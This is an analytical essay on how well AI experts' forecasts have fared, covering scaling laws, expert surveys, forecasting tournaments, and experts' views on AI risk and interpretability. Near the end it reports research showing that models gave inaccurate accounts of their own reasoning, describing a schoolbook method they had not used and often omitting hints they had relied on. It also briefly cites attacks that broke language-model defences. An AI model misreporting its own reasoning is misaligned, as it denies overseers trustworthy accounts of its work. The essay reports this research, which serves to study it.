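Sutton was right about common sense, where a general method trained on more data beat decades of hand-written facts. But his essay gave no dates and did not single out text, and in 2025 he argued that language models were a poor example of his lesson because they depend on what people have written. It would therefore be generous to say he predicted their success. Brooks was right that people still make important choices, but his examples are about how a machine learns, and Sutton had objected mainly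 to telling it what it should know.

### Forty limitations

Ford's interviewees were famous and spoke under their own names. Carla Zoe Cremer, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, interviewed 25 less prominent experts anonymously in 2019 and early 2020, just before GPT-3. Fifteen worked in machine learning or elsewhere in computer science, and the rest included philosophers, psychologists, mathematicians and neuroscientists. She spoke with them for 30 to 60 minutes each, asking what limited deep learning as a route to a system that could match average adults on the cognitive skills used in economically relevant work.

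She chose the experts to get a variety of arguments, so her sample can't show how common a view was. Together they named 40 limitations, some of which overlapped.

Cremer found that the optimists trusted scale. They thought larger networks might develop new skills such as reasoning and planning, and that researchers might already have all the basic ideas. One said that existing techniques would work "given evolutionary amounts of compute". Another expected incremental work, such as training networks on code from GitHub, to lead all the way to superintelligence.

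The pessimists thought essential insights were missing. Few of them believed that more data and computation alone would produce new skills. They thought scaling was infeasible or too inefficient because a network needed disproportionately more data for each new feature. One called the belief that progress would continue "blind faith unsupported by facts", and another had a hunch that deep learning "isn't going anywhere".

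Some of the 40 limitations are easy to score. One was that networks could not build or parse sentences according to the rules of grammar. The claim about building them was already doubtful when the interviews began, since GPT-2 was writing mostly grammatical paragraphs in February 2019. Variable binding (keeping track of which thing fills which role) now causes few problems for models that write long programs full of named variables.

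The claims about adversarial attacks and data have held up better. In an adversarial attack, someone makes a small, deliberate change to the input that causes the system to go wrong. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues broke 12 published defences for language models, most of them with a success rate above 90 per cent. One researcher also named conscious perception as a bottleneck, a claim that remains undecided because there is no agreed test for it.

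Cremer then looked for questions that optimists and pessimists both used to support their opposing positions, and found five.

| Disputed question in 2019–20 | Where it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Do neural networks form abstract representations effectively? | Yes for many puzzles and for mathematics, though they need far more data than people |
| Should their ability to generalise inspire optimism? | Mostly yes: they have proved theorems that nobody had proved |
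| Is it necessary, possible and feasible to build compressed, causal models of the world with deep learning? | Possible in small cases; whether human-level AI needs them is undecided |
| Will complex enough surroundings make long-term planning emerge? | Planning did emerge, but in networks that had first learned from text |
| Will deep learning support, and require, learning by acting in a complex, real environment? | It supports such learning; language and mathematics did not require a physical environment, and robots may |

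The optimists have done better on these questions. They were right that new skills would emerge from scale, which was the main point in dispute. Whether scale is enough to match people in all areas remains undecided, and the pessimists' case that something is missing is strongest for robots. Cremer also regularly asked why nobody could yet automate the discussion section of a scientific paper. Within three years, anyone with a ChatGPT account could produce at least a passable one.

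*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) describes a method in which experts map how AI milestones depend on one another, so that governments can watch for early warning signs. The method should work well when abilities arrive one at a time, but scaling brought several at once, which leaves less time between the warning and the event.

### What a scaling law predicts

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI gave the bet on size a formula. They trained language models of many sizes on varying amounts of text and measured the loss. With size and data chosen to suit the computation available, the loss closely followed

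$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.05},$$

where $C$ is the computation used in training and $C_c$ is a constant. Ten times the computation multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$, a fall of 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes $2^{20}$, or about a million times as much. So the returns were poor but dependable, and a company could estimate them before paying for a large model.

The law also depended on the kind of network. Kaplan and colleagues found that an older kind, the LSTM, hardly got better at using text more than about 100 tokens back, while transformers continued to improve. Some of the progress that people credit to scale is therefore due to the transformer, which researchers at Google invented in 2017.

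Kaplan and colleagues advised anyone with ten times the computation to make the network 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that this was wrong and that both should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times. They fitted

$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. No amount of scaling removes the 1.69, since even a perfect predictor can't know exactly what somebody will write next. The other two terms are the cost of having too small a network and too little text.

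DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.99, of which 0.25 comes from the shortage of text. Chinchilla used about the same computation for 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, and its predicted loss is 1.94. Although the predicted losses differ by only 0.05, Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on an exam covering 57 subjects and Gopher scored 60. A later re-analysis corrected the formula's constants without much changing the recommended balance between weights and text.

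The formula doesn't predict exam scores, so a smooth fall in loss gave little warning of what models would be able to do. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a task needs an answer of ten tokens, all correct, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right.

| Chance of each right token | Loss per token | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.22 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 35% |
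| 95% | 0.05 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 90% |

When an answer is marked correct only if every token is right, steady improvement in single tokens produces a sudden improvement in whole answers. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many abilities seemed to appear suddenly because of this strict marking. That explains the shape of some curves, but we can't use it to predict where on the curve an ability becomes useful. The loss is also an average over all the text, and sums and proofs are a tiny part of that text, so a model can get much better at either while the loss barely changes.

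OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's results from smaller models, but not all of them. It accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, and it also predicted how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve. But on one task, judging whether a bet had been wise regardless of how it turned out, larger models had been doing worse, and GPT-4 reversed the trend by getting nearly everything right.

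### The wall

Marcus opened his January 2018 paper *Deep learning* by asking whether the field was approaching a wall. He argued that deep learning had no general way to handle cases outside its training space, so human-level AI would need "different kinds of solutions". He also feared that disappointed investors would abandon AI, as they had in the 1970s.

He repeated the warning in March 2022 in an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He pointed out that scaling laws were observations, not laws of nature, and might stop holding at any time. The objection was sound but its timing was unlucky, because ChatGPT appeared that November and GPT-4 four months later. In November 2024, after reports that OpenAI's next large model had disappointed the company, he said that language models had reached diminishing returns.

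Other researchers shared his doubts. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those asked, 76 per cent said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to human-level AI. Whether they were right is undecided, and may stay so, because respondents could disagree about whether "current approaches" included the reasoning models that had arrived six months earlier. They could also doubt that scaling would lead to human-level AI and still expect it to improve AI a great deal.

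Marcus's 2024 warning seems to have held up better than his earlier ones, at least for pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Epoch AI found dramatic benchmark gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as it had from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

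But for much of this time OpenAI was not making its models bigger, so it was not testing whether scaling had hit a wall. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* estimates that GPT-4o had around 200 billion weights, about a tenth as many as GPT-4. GPT-4o's loss was about the same, so better methods or more training text had made up for its smaller size. GPT-4.5, which was larger, had a lower loss. The evidence from these years suggests that larger-scale pretraining still worked but was, for a while, a worse use of money than reinforcement learning.

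The claim that deep learning was hitting a wall has not held up, since the reasoning models are also deep networks. The narrower claim, that pretraining ever larger models would not be enough to keep up the pace, has partly held up. By November 2025 Sutskever had come to a similar view, calling the previous five years an age of scaling and saying that AI was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers.

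### The fall in loss in 2026

A year later OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on code from its own systems that it had kept out of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that companies use such figures to agree on limits for AI development. He also thinks that the many techniques in modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a network to predict a very large body of data.

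The figures are in log-perplexity, another name for the loss. Reversing the logarithm gives a typical probability for the right token. Most of the losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
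| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Nobody could guess from the last column that models would start proving famous theorems at about 47 per cent. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "not one soul upon the Earth" predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's expectation for the next range is equally unspecific. Kaplan writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, which is true of strength in general but not of which abilities the model will have.

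The loss began to fall about seven times faster in February 2026, according to Cotra and Denain of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Scaling laws would lead one to expect the opposite, because each further reduction costs more than the last. As a rough illustration, a fall of 0.156 in a year from a starting point of 0.90 would require

$$\left(\frac{0.90}{0.744}\right)^{20} \approx 45$$

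times as much computation on Kaplan's 2020 formula. The exponent for OpenAI's code is surely different, but 45-fold growth in a year is so far above the usual four- or fivefold that more of the same probably can't account for the whole fall.

An alternative explanation is that OpenAI found better methods, perhaps with help from its own models. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, offers a more mundane one. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president described the model of March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company had fixed its problems, it could apply two years of ordinary improvements and use the computing power that had built up. On this account, both scale and new methods contributed, and the change was sudden because it had been delayed. This fits the dates well, though gw does not claim to know that it is true.

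The chart can't settle the matter because it plots loss against time. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same figures plotted against computation, which would show how much came from scale. Mowshowitz also reports that Toby Ord suspects an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that there is little test data. Recent models may also train on more code, which would make them look better than they are on a test made of code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared 19 models that anyone can download and found much the same results on web pages as on code, so the extra code is probably not a large part of the explanation.

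The sevenfold acceleration in loss has not brought a matching acceleration in what models can do. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indices of overall capability show no such break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output.

### How the work divides

Some researchers have tried to measure how much each factor contributed to progress in pretraining. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. By 2025, better text had cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better networks and training methods had cut it by a factor of 3.7, for a combined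 gain of 44-fold. In just the first four of those years, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the computation used to train OpenAI's best model grew about 10,000-fold.

By those numbers, scale accounted for most of the improvement. The largest share of the rest came from choosing and cleaning text, which nobody in 2018 had called a bottleneck. The experiment used little computation and fairly easy tests, so it may have missed improvements that matter only in large models. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated faster progress in methods, with the computation needed for a given result halving about every eight months, but they too attributed most of the gains to scale.

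After 2023, a larger share of progress came from something other than better prediction of text. Ivanov estimates that share at about half (between 35 and 75 per cent) for downloadable reasoning models. The best of these models improved by 13.3 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, while those with the same pretraining loss still improved by 6.9. He isn't sure that his estimate also applies to the leading companies' models.

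Much of that half is reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four measures at about the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a test that gives a model only five attempts and no tools, conditions the new training had not focused on. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. This is roughly what we would expect if each company sped up when it got large-scale reasoning training to work.

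Scale accounted for most of the progress until about 2023, and since then new training methods have contributed perhaps as much. The two are hard to separate, because companies scaled up reinforcement learning as soon as they had a version that worked. The optimists in Cremer's interviews underestimated how much a new training method would add. The pessimists were right to expect one, but it worked by rewarding correct answers, and it produced reasoning before anyone had worked out what reasoning is.

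People outside the companies may not be able to do this calculation for 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

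## How accurate the experts' dated forecasts have been

A forecast with a date is easier to check than a claim about what caused progress, and if it also has a probability, it can be scored numerically. Few of the claims in Ford's book included both. LeCun attached no probability to his ten-year estimate, and Brooks mostly gave the earliest year in which he thought something could happen. But researchers have also answered surveys that asked for both dates and probabilities, and the oldest of these can now be scored.

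The usual measure is the Brier score. For $N$ forecasts it is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose someone gives an 80 per cent chance that a program will beat the best poker players by a certain date, and a 30 per cent chance that a robot will fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant. The program wins and the robot fails. The first forecast costs $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ and the second costs $(0.3-0)^2 = 0.09$, so the score is 0.065.

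Lower Brier scores are better. Always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores about 0.33 on average. Exaggerating one's confidence worsens the expected score. Someone who believes that an event is 70 per cent likely can expect a score of 0.21 for saying so, and 0.30 for claiming to be certain.

### Ford's eighteen guesses

Ford asked each person for the year by which human-level AI would have at least a 50 per cent chance of existing. Five declined to answer. Ford listed the other 18 guesses at the back of the book but named only two of the people who made them, Ray Kurzweil (2029) and Brooks (2200). The mean was 2099 and the median 2093. Fourteen of the 18 chose 2068 or later.

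Thirteen of the guesses are a multiple of ten years after 2018, such as 50 or 100 years, and three of the rest are round years such as 2080. Most people were probably expressing a feeling that human-level AI was a long way off rather than calculating a date. Ford called the survey very informal.

Ford also noticed that his group was more pessimistic than others. Most earlier surveys had given dates for human-level AI between 2040 and 2050. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a median in that range and a 90% chance by 2075. Some of their respondents had attended conferences on human-level AI, which presumably attract people who think it is coming. But a 2016 survey of ordinary machine-learning researchers gave 2061, which was also earlier than the date from Ford's group of famous researchers.

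None of the 18 dates has arrived, so nobody can say yet which were right. A 50 per cent date is also hard to refute, because it allows for a good chance that the event will come much earlier or later. If the chance were the same every year, even odds by 2093 would mean a chance by 2030 of

$$1 - 0.5^{12/75} \approx 10\%.$$

That forecast would receive a penalty of 0.80 if human-level AI arrived by then and 0.01 if it didn't. Because all 18 people were guessing about the same event, its arrival would be only one piece of evidence about their judgement.

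### Two hours of conversation

Hinton thought the question misconceived because he didn't expect AI to arrive as a single system that was good at everything, so Ford asked him about the two-hour Turing test instead. In the Packt Publishing interview, Hinton saw "a reasonable amount of probability" that AI would pass it in 10 to 100 years, but a very small probability that it would do so before the end of the next decade. He also thought there was a big probability that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered virus, would wipe out humanity within the century.

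Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported the best-known recent experiment in 2025. Each judge spent five minutes exchanging typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a young, slangy internet user, and 36 per cent of the time without that instruction.

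Machines have passed the five-minute version of the Turing test. Two hours would give a judge time to teach the other party a new game, return to a remark from an hour earlier, or try hundreds of trick questions. Hinton's forecast is still undecided. Its first part expires at about the end of 2029, which is also the deadline for a $20,000 bet that Kurzweil made in 2002 on a test with two-hour interviews. In 2023, Hinton said that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI to take 20 to 50 years, but that he now thought it might take 20 years or less.

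### Thirty-two milestones

The 2016 survey offers a better test. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues questioned 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked about human-level AI and about 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. For each task, the researchers estimated how many years it would take for the chance of its being feasible to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could choose to do it and succeed within a year.

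Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked the answers six and a half years after the survey. He allowed a year for the laboratories to do the work, so he tested what the researchers had expected to be feasible after five and a half years. He estimated that they had expected about nine of the milestones, and judged that ten had happened. To score the forecasts, he rounded each probability down to the nearest of the three levels, or up to 10 per cent if it was lower. His table of milestones gives the following penalties.

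| Rounded forecast | Milestones | Reached | Not reached | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 (0.81 each) | 18 (0.01 each) | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 (0.25 each) | 4 (0.25 each) | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 (0.01) | 0 | 0.01 |

The penalties add up to 6.80, and dividing by 32 gives a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore also calculated how the researchers would have scored with different dates. The score would have been about 0.27 if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner. Even a shift by a factor of 1.2 in either direction made the score worse, so as a group they had judged the overall pace of progress well.

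The experts were less accurate about where progress would come. Six milestones with a rounded forecast of 10 per cent happened, and these account for 4.86 of the 6.80 points. The six were turning a photograph into a video, transcribing speech, writing Python code, explaining moves in a game, and answering two kinds of difficult question. All but the first involve language or code. Four milestones with at least even odds had not happened. Three were computer games, including StarCraft and Angry Birds, and the fourth was folding laundry. Levermore likewise concludes that AI moved faster than expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

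The score is weak evidence about this, because someone who expected nine of the 32 milestones to be met, without knowing which, would give each a 28 per cent chance and score 0.22, almost the same as the researchers. The researchers' dates did contain some information. When Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random, the score worsened to 0.31, although that shuffle was unlucky and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. But the researchers were too confident that the language tasks were far off, which cancelled out whatever they gained from knowing something about the order.

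Levermore thought that his rounding treated the researchers unfairly, but it seems to matter little, since reading the probabilities off straight lines between their dates also gives about 0.22. His other caveats are more serious. He had to judge which milestones had been reached, and his 90 per cent confidence interval for the number is 7 to 15. For example, he counted StarCraft as unreached, though by 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of the game's players. He also could not see what laboratories had achieved in private. And the 32 milestones are not fully independent tests, because one good language model could achieve several of them at once.

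The wording of the questions also affected the answers. Researchers who were asked for the year with a 50 per cent chance of an AI song in the top forty gave a median answer of ten years away, but others who were asked for the chance of such a song within ten years gave a median of only 27.5 per cent. Levermore scored only the first kind of forecast, and the same community might have received a different score if he had been able to use the second.

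### Milestones reached since 2023

In the survey, now ten years old, the researchers gave 28 of the 32 milestones at least an even chance of being reached by 2026. The four exceptions were translating a language new to humanity, writing a *New York Times* bestseller, finding and proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, and winning the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates.

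AI has since done very well on two of those four. The researchers gave AI a 10 per cent chance of reaching the Putnam milestone by 2031 and even odds by 2051. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. The researchers gave even odds of AI reaching the milestone for top theorems by 2066. OpenAI's papers of October 2026 contained proofs that specialists had sought for decades, so machines can do the proving about 40 years before that date. But the milestone also requires them to come up with the theorems, and people had posed most of the problems that OpenAI's models solved.

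AI could do other tasks roughly when the researchers expected. They gave even odds that by 2023 it could write a school essay that would get high marks, and that year Steffen Herbold and colleagues found that teachers rated ChatGPT's essays above those of pupils. Folding laundry took longer than expected. The researchers gave even odds that AI could do it by about the start of 2022. In 2025, Physical Intelligence's robots could fold clothes for hours at a time, though still more slowly than a person.

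In 2023, robots' slower-than-forecast progress offset language models' faster-than-forecast progress in the total. It does so less easily now, because a delay of a few years on laundry is too small to offset an error of several decades on mathematics.

### How the surveys moved

The same surveys asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2016 the combined answer was even odds by 2061. (Levermore gives 2056, which is the simple median of the answers. The later date comes from fitting a curve to each person's answers and then combining the curves, a process that involves several judgement calls, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*)

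A separate team's 2019 survey gave a date of 2060, as did AI Impacts' repeat of its survey in 2022. In October 2023, AI Impacts put nearly the same questions to 2,778 researchers, and the date fell to 2047 (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). After moving by about a year in six years, the forecast had moved by 13 years in little more than one. The 2024 survey apparently moved the date earlier again, judging by the title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which ends "sooner than we thought".

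ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But GPT-3, available for two years by 2022, had already shown most of what was new about language models without moving the average forecast. Many researchers seem to have changed their minds when they could try a chatbot themselves, or when everyone around them was talking about one. Part of the drop might have come from surveying different people, since the 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two. Forecasts for particular tasks also moved earlier, though. According to AI Impacts, the expected wait for an AI-written bestseller fell by more than half, which put the date at about 2030.

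A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should see events come earlier than expected about as often as later. If the forecaster can predict that the next revision will be to an earlier date, they could make that revision now. Three or four surveys are too few to prove that researchers were failing to do this, but their errors on particular tasks since 2022 also suggest that they were.

The answers also contradict each other. In 2023, researchers asked about tasks gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, while those asked about occupations gave even odds that every occupation could be automated by 2116. Machines that could do every task could also do every job, so the two dates should not be 69 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses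 of expert surveys, along with the possibility that optimists are more likely to take part. The 2047 date is therefore better evidence of a change in researchers' outlook than of when machines will reach that level.

### Experts and trained forecasters

Knowing a subject and forecasting well are different skills. Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions about politics and economics in the coming year or so. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For four months the participants made forecasts, argued in teams and wrote down their reasons, with prizes for good ones.

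One question was when an "advanced AI" would exist that could reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with judges trying to catch it out. It also had to answer questions from many fields, solve programming problems at the level of a job interview, and learn a difficult Atari game within 100 hours of play. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives a median date of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the experts. Only nine of the experts who answered specialised in AI. During the tournament, the superforecasters' dates moved closer together, while the AI specialists' dates moved further apart.

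The participants expected a long wait for reasons that also appear in Ford's book. Some wrote that scaling laws might stop holding, so that progress would need new breakthroughs, and that generalisation was hard. Forecasting ended on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. In a survey afterwards, superforecasters gave a 3.8 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070, and a 3 per cent chance that it would do so before 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because the period to 2100 includes the years before 2070, so people who forecast near-term events carefully can evidently be careless about long-term ones.

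By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the 172 questions. On these, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups did much better than members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend.

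Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent. The Brier penalties for these forecasts are 0.95 and 0.84, close to the maximum of 1. Both groups had also expected clean hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

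The institute now runs a larger panel, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and staff of AI companies. They answer regular surveys alongside superforecasters and members of the public. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares some of the panel's answers with what happened. The table compares both projects' forecasts with the results.

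| Question and year asked | Experts | Superforecasters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 (2022) | 8.6% chance | 2.3% chance | July 2025 |
| Scores models reached on MATH, a set of competition problems (2022) | 21.4% chance | 9.3% chance | Happened |
| Scores models reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects (2022) | 25% chance | 7.2% chance | Happened |
| Scores models reached on QuALITY, questions about long passages (2022) | 43.5% chance | 20.1% chance | Happened |
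| Score on FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems, by 2030 (2025) | 75% | – | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software task done with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 (April–May 2026) | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

The last row measures a task by how long it takes a skilled person. Before the survey closed, a model had already almost reached the level both groups forecast for the end of the year.

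The biggest miss was again in mathematics. In August and September 2025 the panel considered whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance of this by 2040, with a quarter giving more than 81 per cent and another quarter less than 30. This happened about a year later. AI Impacts' researchers were even further off in December 2024, with a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem of that kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the proof appeared, forecasters still expected it in 2035.

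Todd argued in 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in showing that the sceptics were wrong. But he openly admits his own failures, such as the 7 per cent chance he gave, as a member of the panel, to AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027. He thinks the heads of AI companies came closest, if one allows six to 18 months for what they promised in six. The panel did better on how people use AI than on what AI can do. Most members expected AI to assist with about 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 per cent. Like most forecasters, Todd expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and there has been none.

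Superforecasters seem to have learned more from their mistakes than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the superforecasters' median year for human-level AI, defined as matching very good professionals at almost all non-physical work, was 2047, while the experts' was 2050. Four years earlier, under a different definition, the superforecasters had expected human-level AI 14 years later than the experts did.

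These dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such an AI exists, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. Allowing for the other 20 per cent moves the experts' date for even odds to about 2058. The panel also answered before that autumn's mathematical results, so its next dates may well be earlier.

### Why the pace was easier to forecast than the route

In 2016 researchers got the number of milestones nearly right, but in 2018 some of the best of them were wrong about how AI would advance. One reason is that people can predict a date correctly without knowing the method. Someone who extends a trend in test scores doesn't need to know whether the next gain will come from more text, a better network or reinforcement learning. Predicting the method requires knowing which idea will work before anyone has made it work, and a researcher who was sure of that in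 2018 could have built it.

Averaging also helps numerical forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was far more accurate than a typical individual's because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The milestone dates were medians of many answers, but each claim about a route came from one person with one research programme, and proposals as different as Pearl's causal diagrams and LeCun's learning from video can't be averaged.

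However, the contrast is partly due to which tasks the survey included. Of the milestones other than the three games and the laundry, the researchers expected about seven by 2023, and ten happened. Like most of Ford's interviewees, they did not foresee that training on text would produce a range of abilities at about the same time. They also tended to assume that what is hard for people would be hard for machines. They expected robots to fold laundry by about 2022 and AI to produce top theorems by 2066, but by late 2026 AI was better at producing theorems than at folding laundry.

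## How much weight expert judgement deserves in forecasting alignment

Alignment forecasting means predicting whether, when and how advanced AI will fail to act as its developers intend. Nobody can yet check the accuracy of such forecasts for systems more capable than people, so those who want an answer tend to ask experts. Ford asked them in 2018 and wrote that nobody can predict the future, but that their opinions deserved "significant weight".

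### What they told Ford about risk

When Ford raised the fear that machines might escape human control, some researchers answered by pointing to what machines lacked. Yann LeCun, who did so most openly, said in the interview published by Packt that people were worrying about brakes and safety belts before anyone had invented the internal combustion engine, and that the engine was considerably harder to invent than the brakes.

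LeCun also had arguments that didn't depend on AI missing anything. He thought the desire to take over the world went with testosterone, not intelligence. He thought developers could train a machine to behave well, as parents do with children, so they wouldn't have to specify its goals perfectly in advance. He did not believe in a sudden leap far beyond human intelligence, since every physical process runs into friction and limited resources. And if a general AI went wrong, he thought people could probably build a specialised one to destroy it.

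Yoshua Bengio called such scenarios science fiction and said that they did not fit the way people built AI, though he had no idea whether that would change in a few decades. Geoffrey Hinton considered nuclear war and an engineered virus much bigger threats to humanity than AI. He gave no reason for placing AI lower, but he had just said that machines would take a long time to reason as well as people.

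Demis Hassabis took the problem more seriously. He thought controlling advanced AI needed a lot more research, and that some questions were so hard that people should start on them well before they needed the answers. He was still very confident of success. He said researchers had only just built systems worth studying and had barely begun to reverse-engineer them. He forecast that "over the next decade, most of these systems won't be black-box," and expected this to show people how to control the systems and what their mathematical limits were.

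LeCun's comparison combines a claim about timing (the engine is far off) with a claim about difficulty (brakes are easier). Only the second is about alignment, and the history of cars is not very reassuring about difficulty. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, more than 70 years after the first petrol cars. Carmakers could take that long to learn because each crash killed only a few people, so the comparison works for AI only if its early failures are also small.

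### Hassabis's black boxes

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose workings they can't understand. Interpretability research tries to explain those workings. Hassabis's forecast covers the decade ending in 2028, so it is still undecided.

It has held up best for the kind of system available to him at the time. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's network represented many of the concepts that human chess players use. Researchers later extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters.

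Language models are far larger and do far more. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic broke down the internal activity of a Claude model into millions of components, called features, many of which matched recognisable ideas. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified that feature, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

A year later they traced how features influence one another within a single answer. When a Claude model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the sum and another computed the last digit. Its explanation of how it had done this instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

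This was real progress, but the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts tested. In March 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team reported that features like these were worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and the team cut back its work on them.

The steps that reasoning models write out give a different view of how they work, but can be incomplete. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic put hints about the answer in the questions. When a model used a hint, its written steps mentioned it 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1.

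The second half of the forecast, about knowing the limits of these systems, seems to have held up no better. Nobody can yet tell from a model's loss which abilities it will have. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 study from the research organisation RAND, lists continuous insight into models' abilities among the things the field still lacks.

Hassabis was right that experiments on working systems would teach researchers a great deal. But the forecast will fail for the leading language models unless interpretability advances abruptly in the next two years. Such an advance is possible, given what AI did in mathematics in 2026.

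### Two reversals

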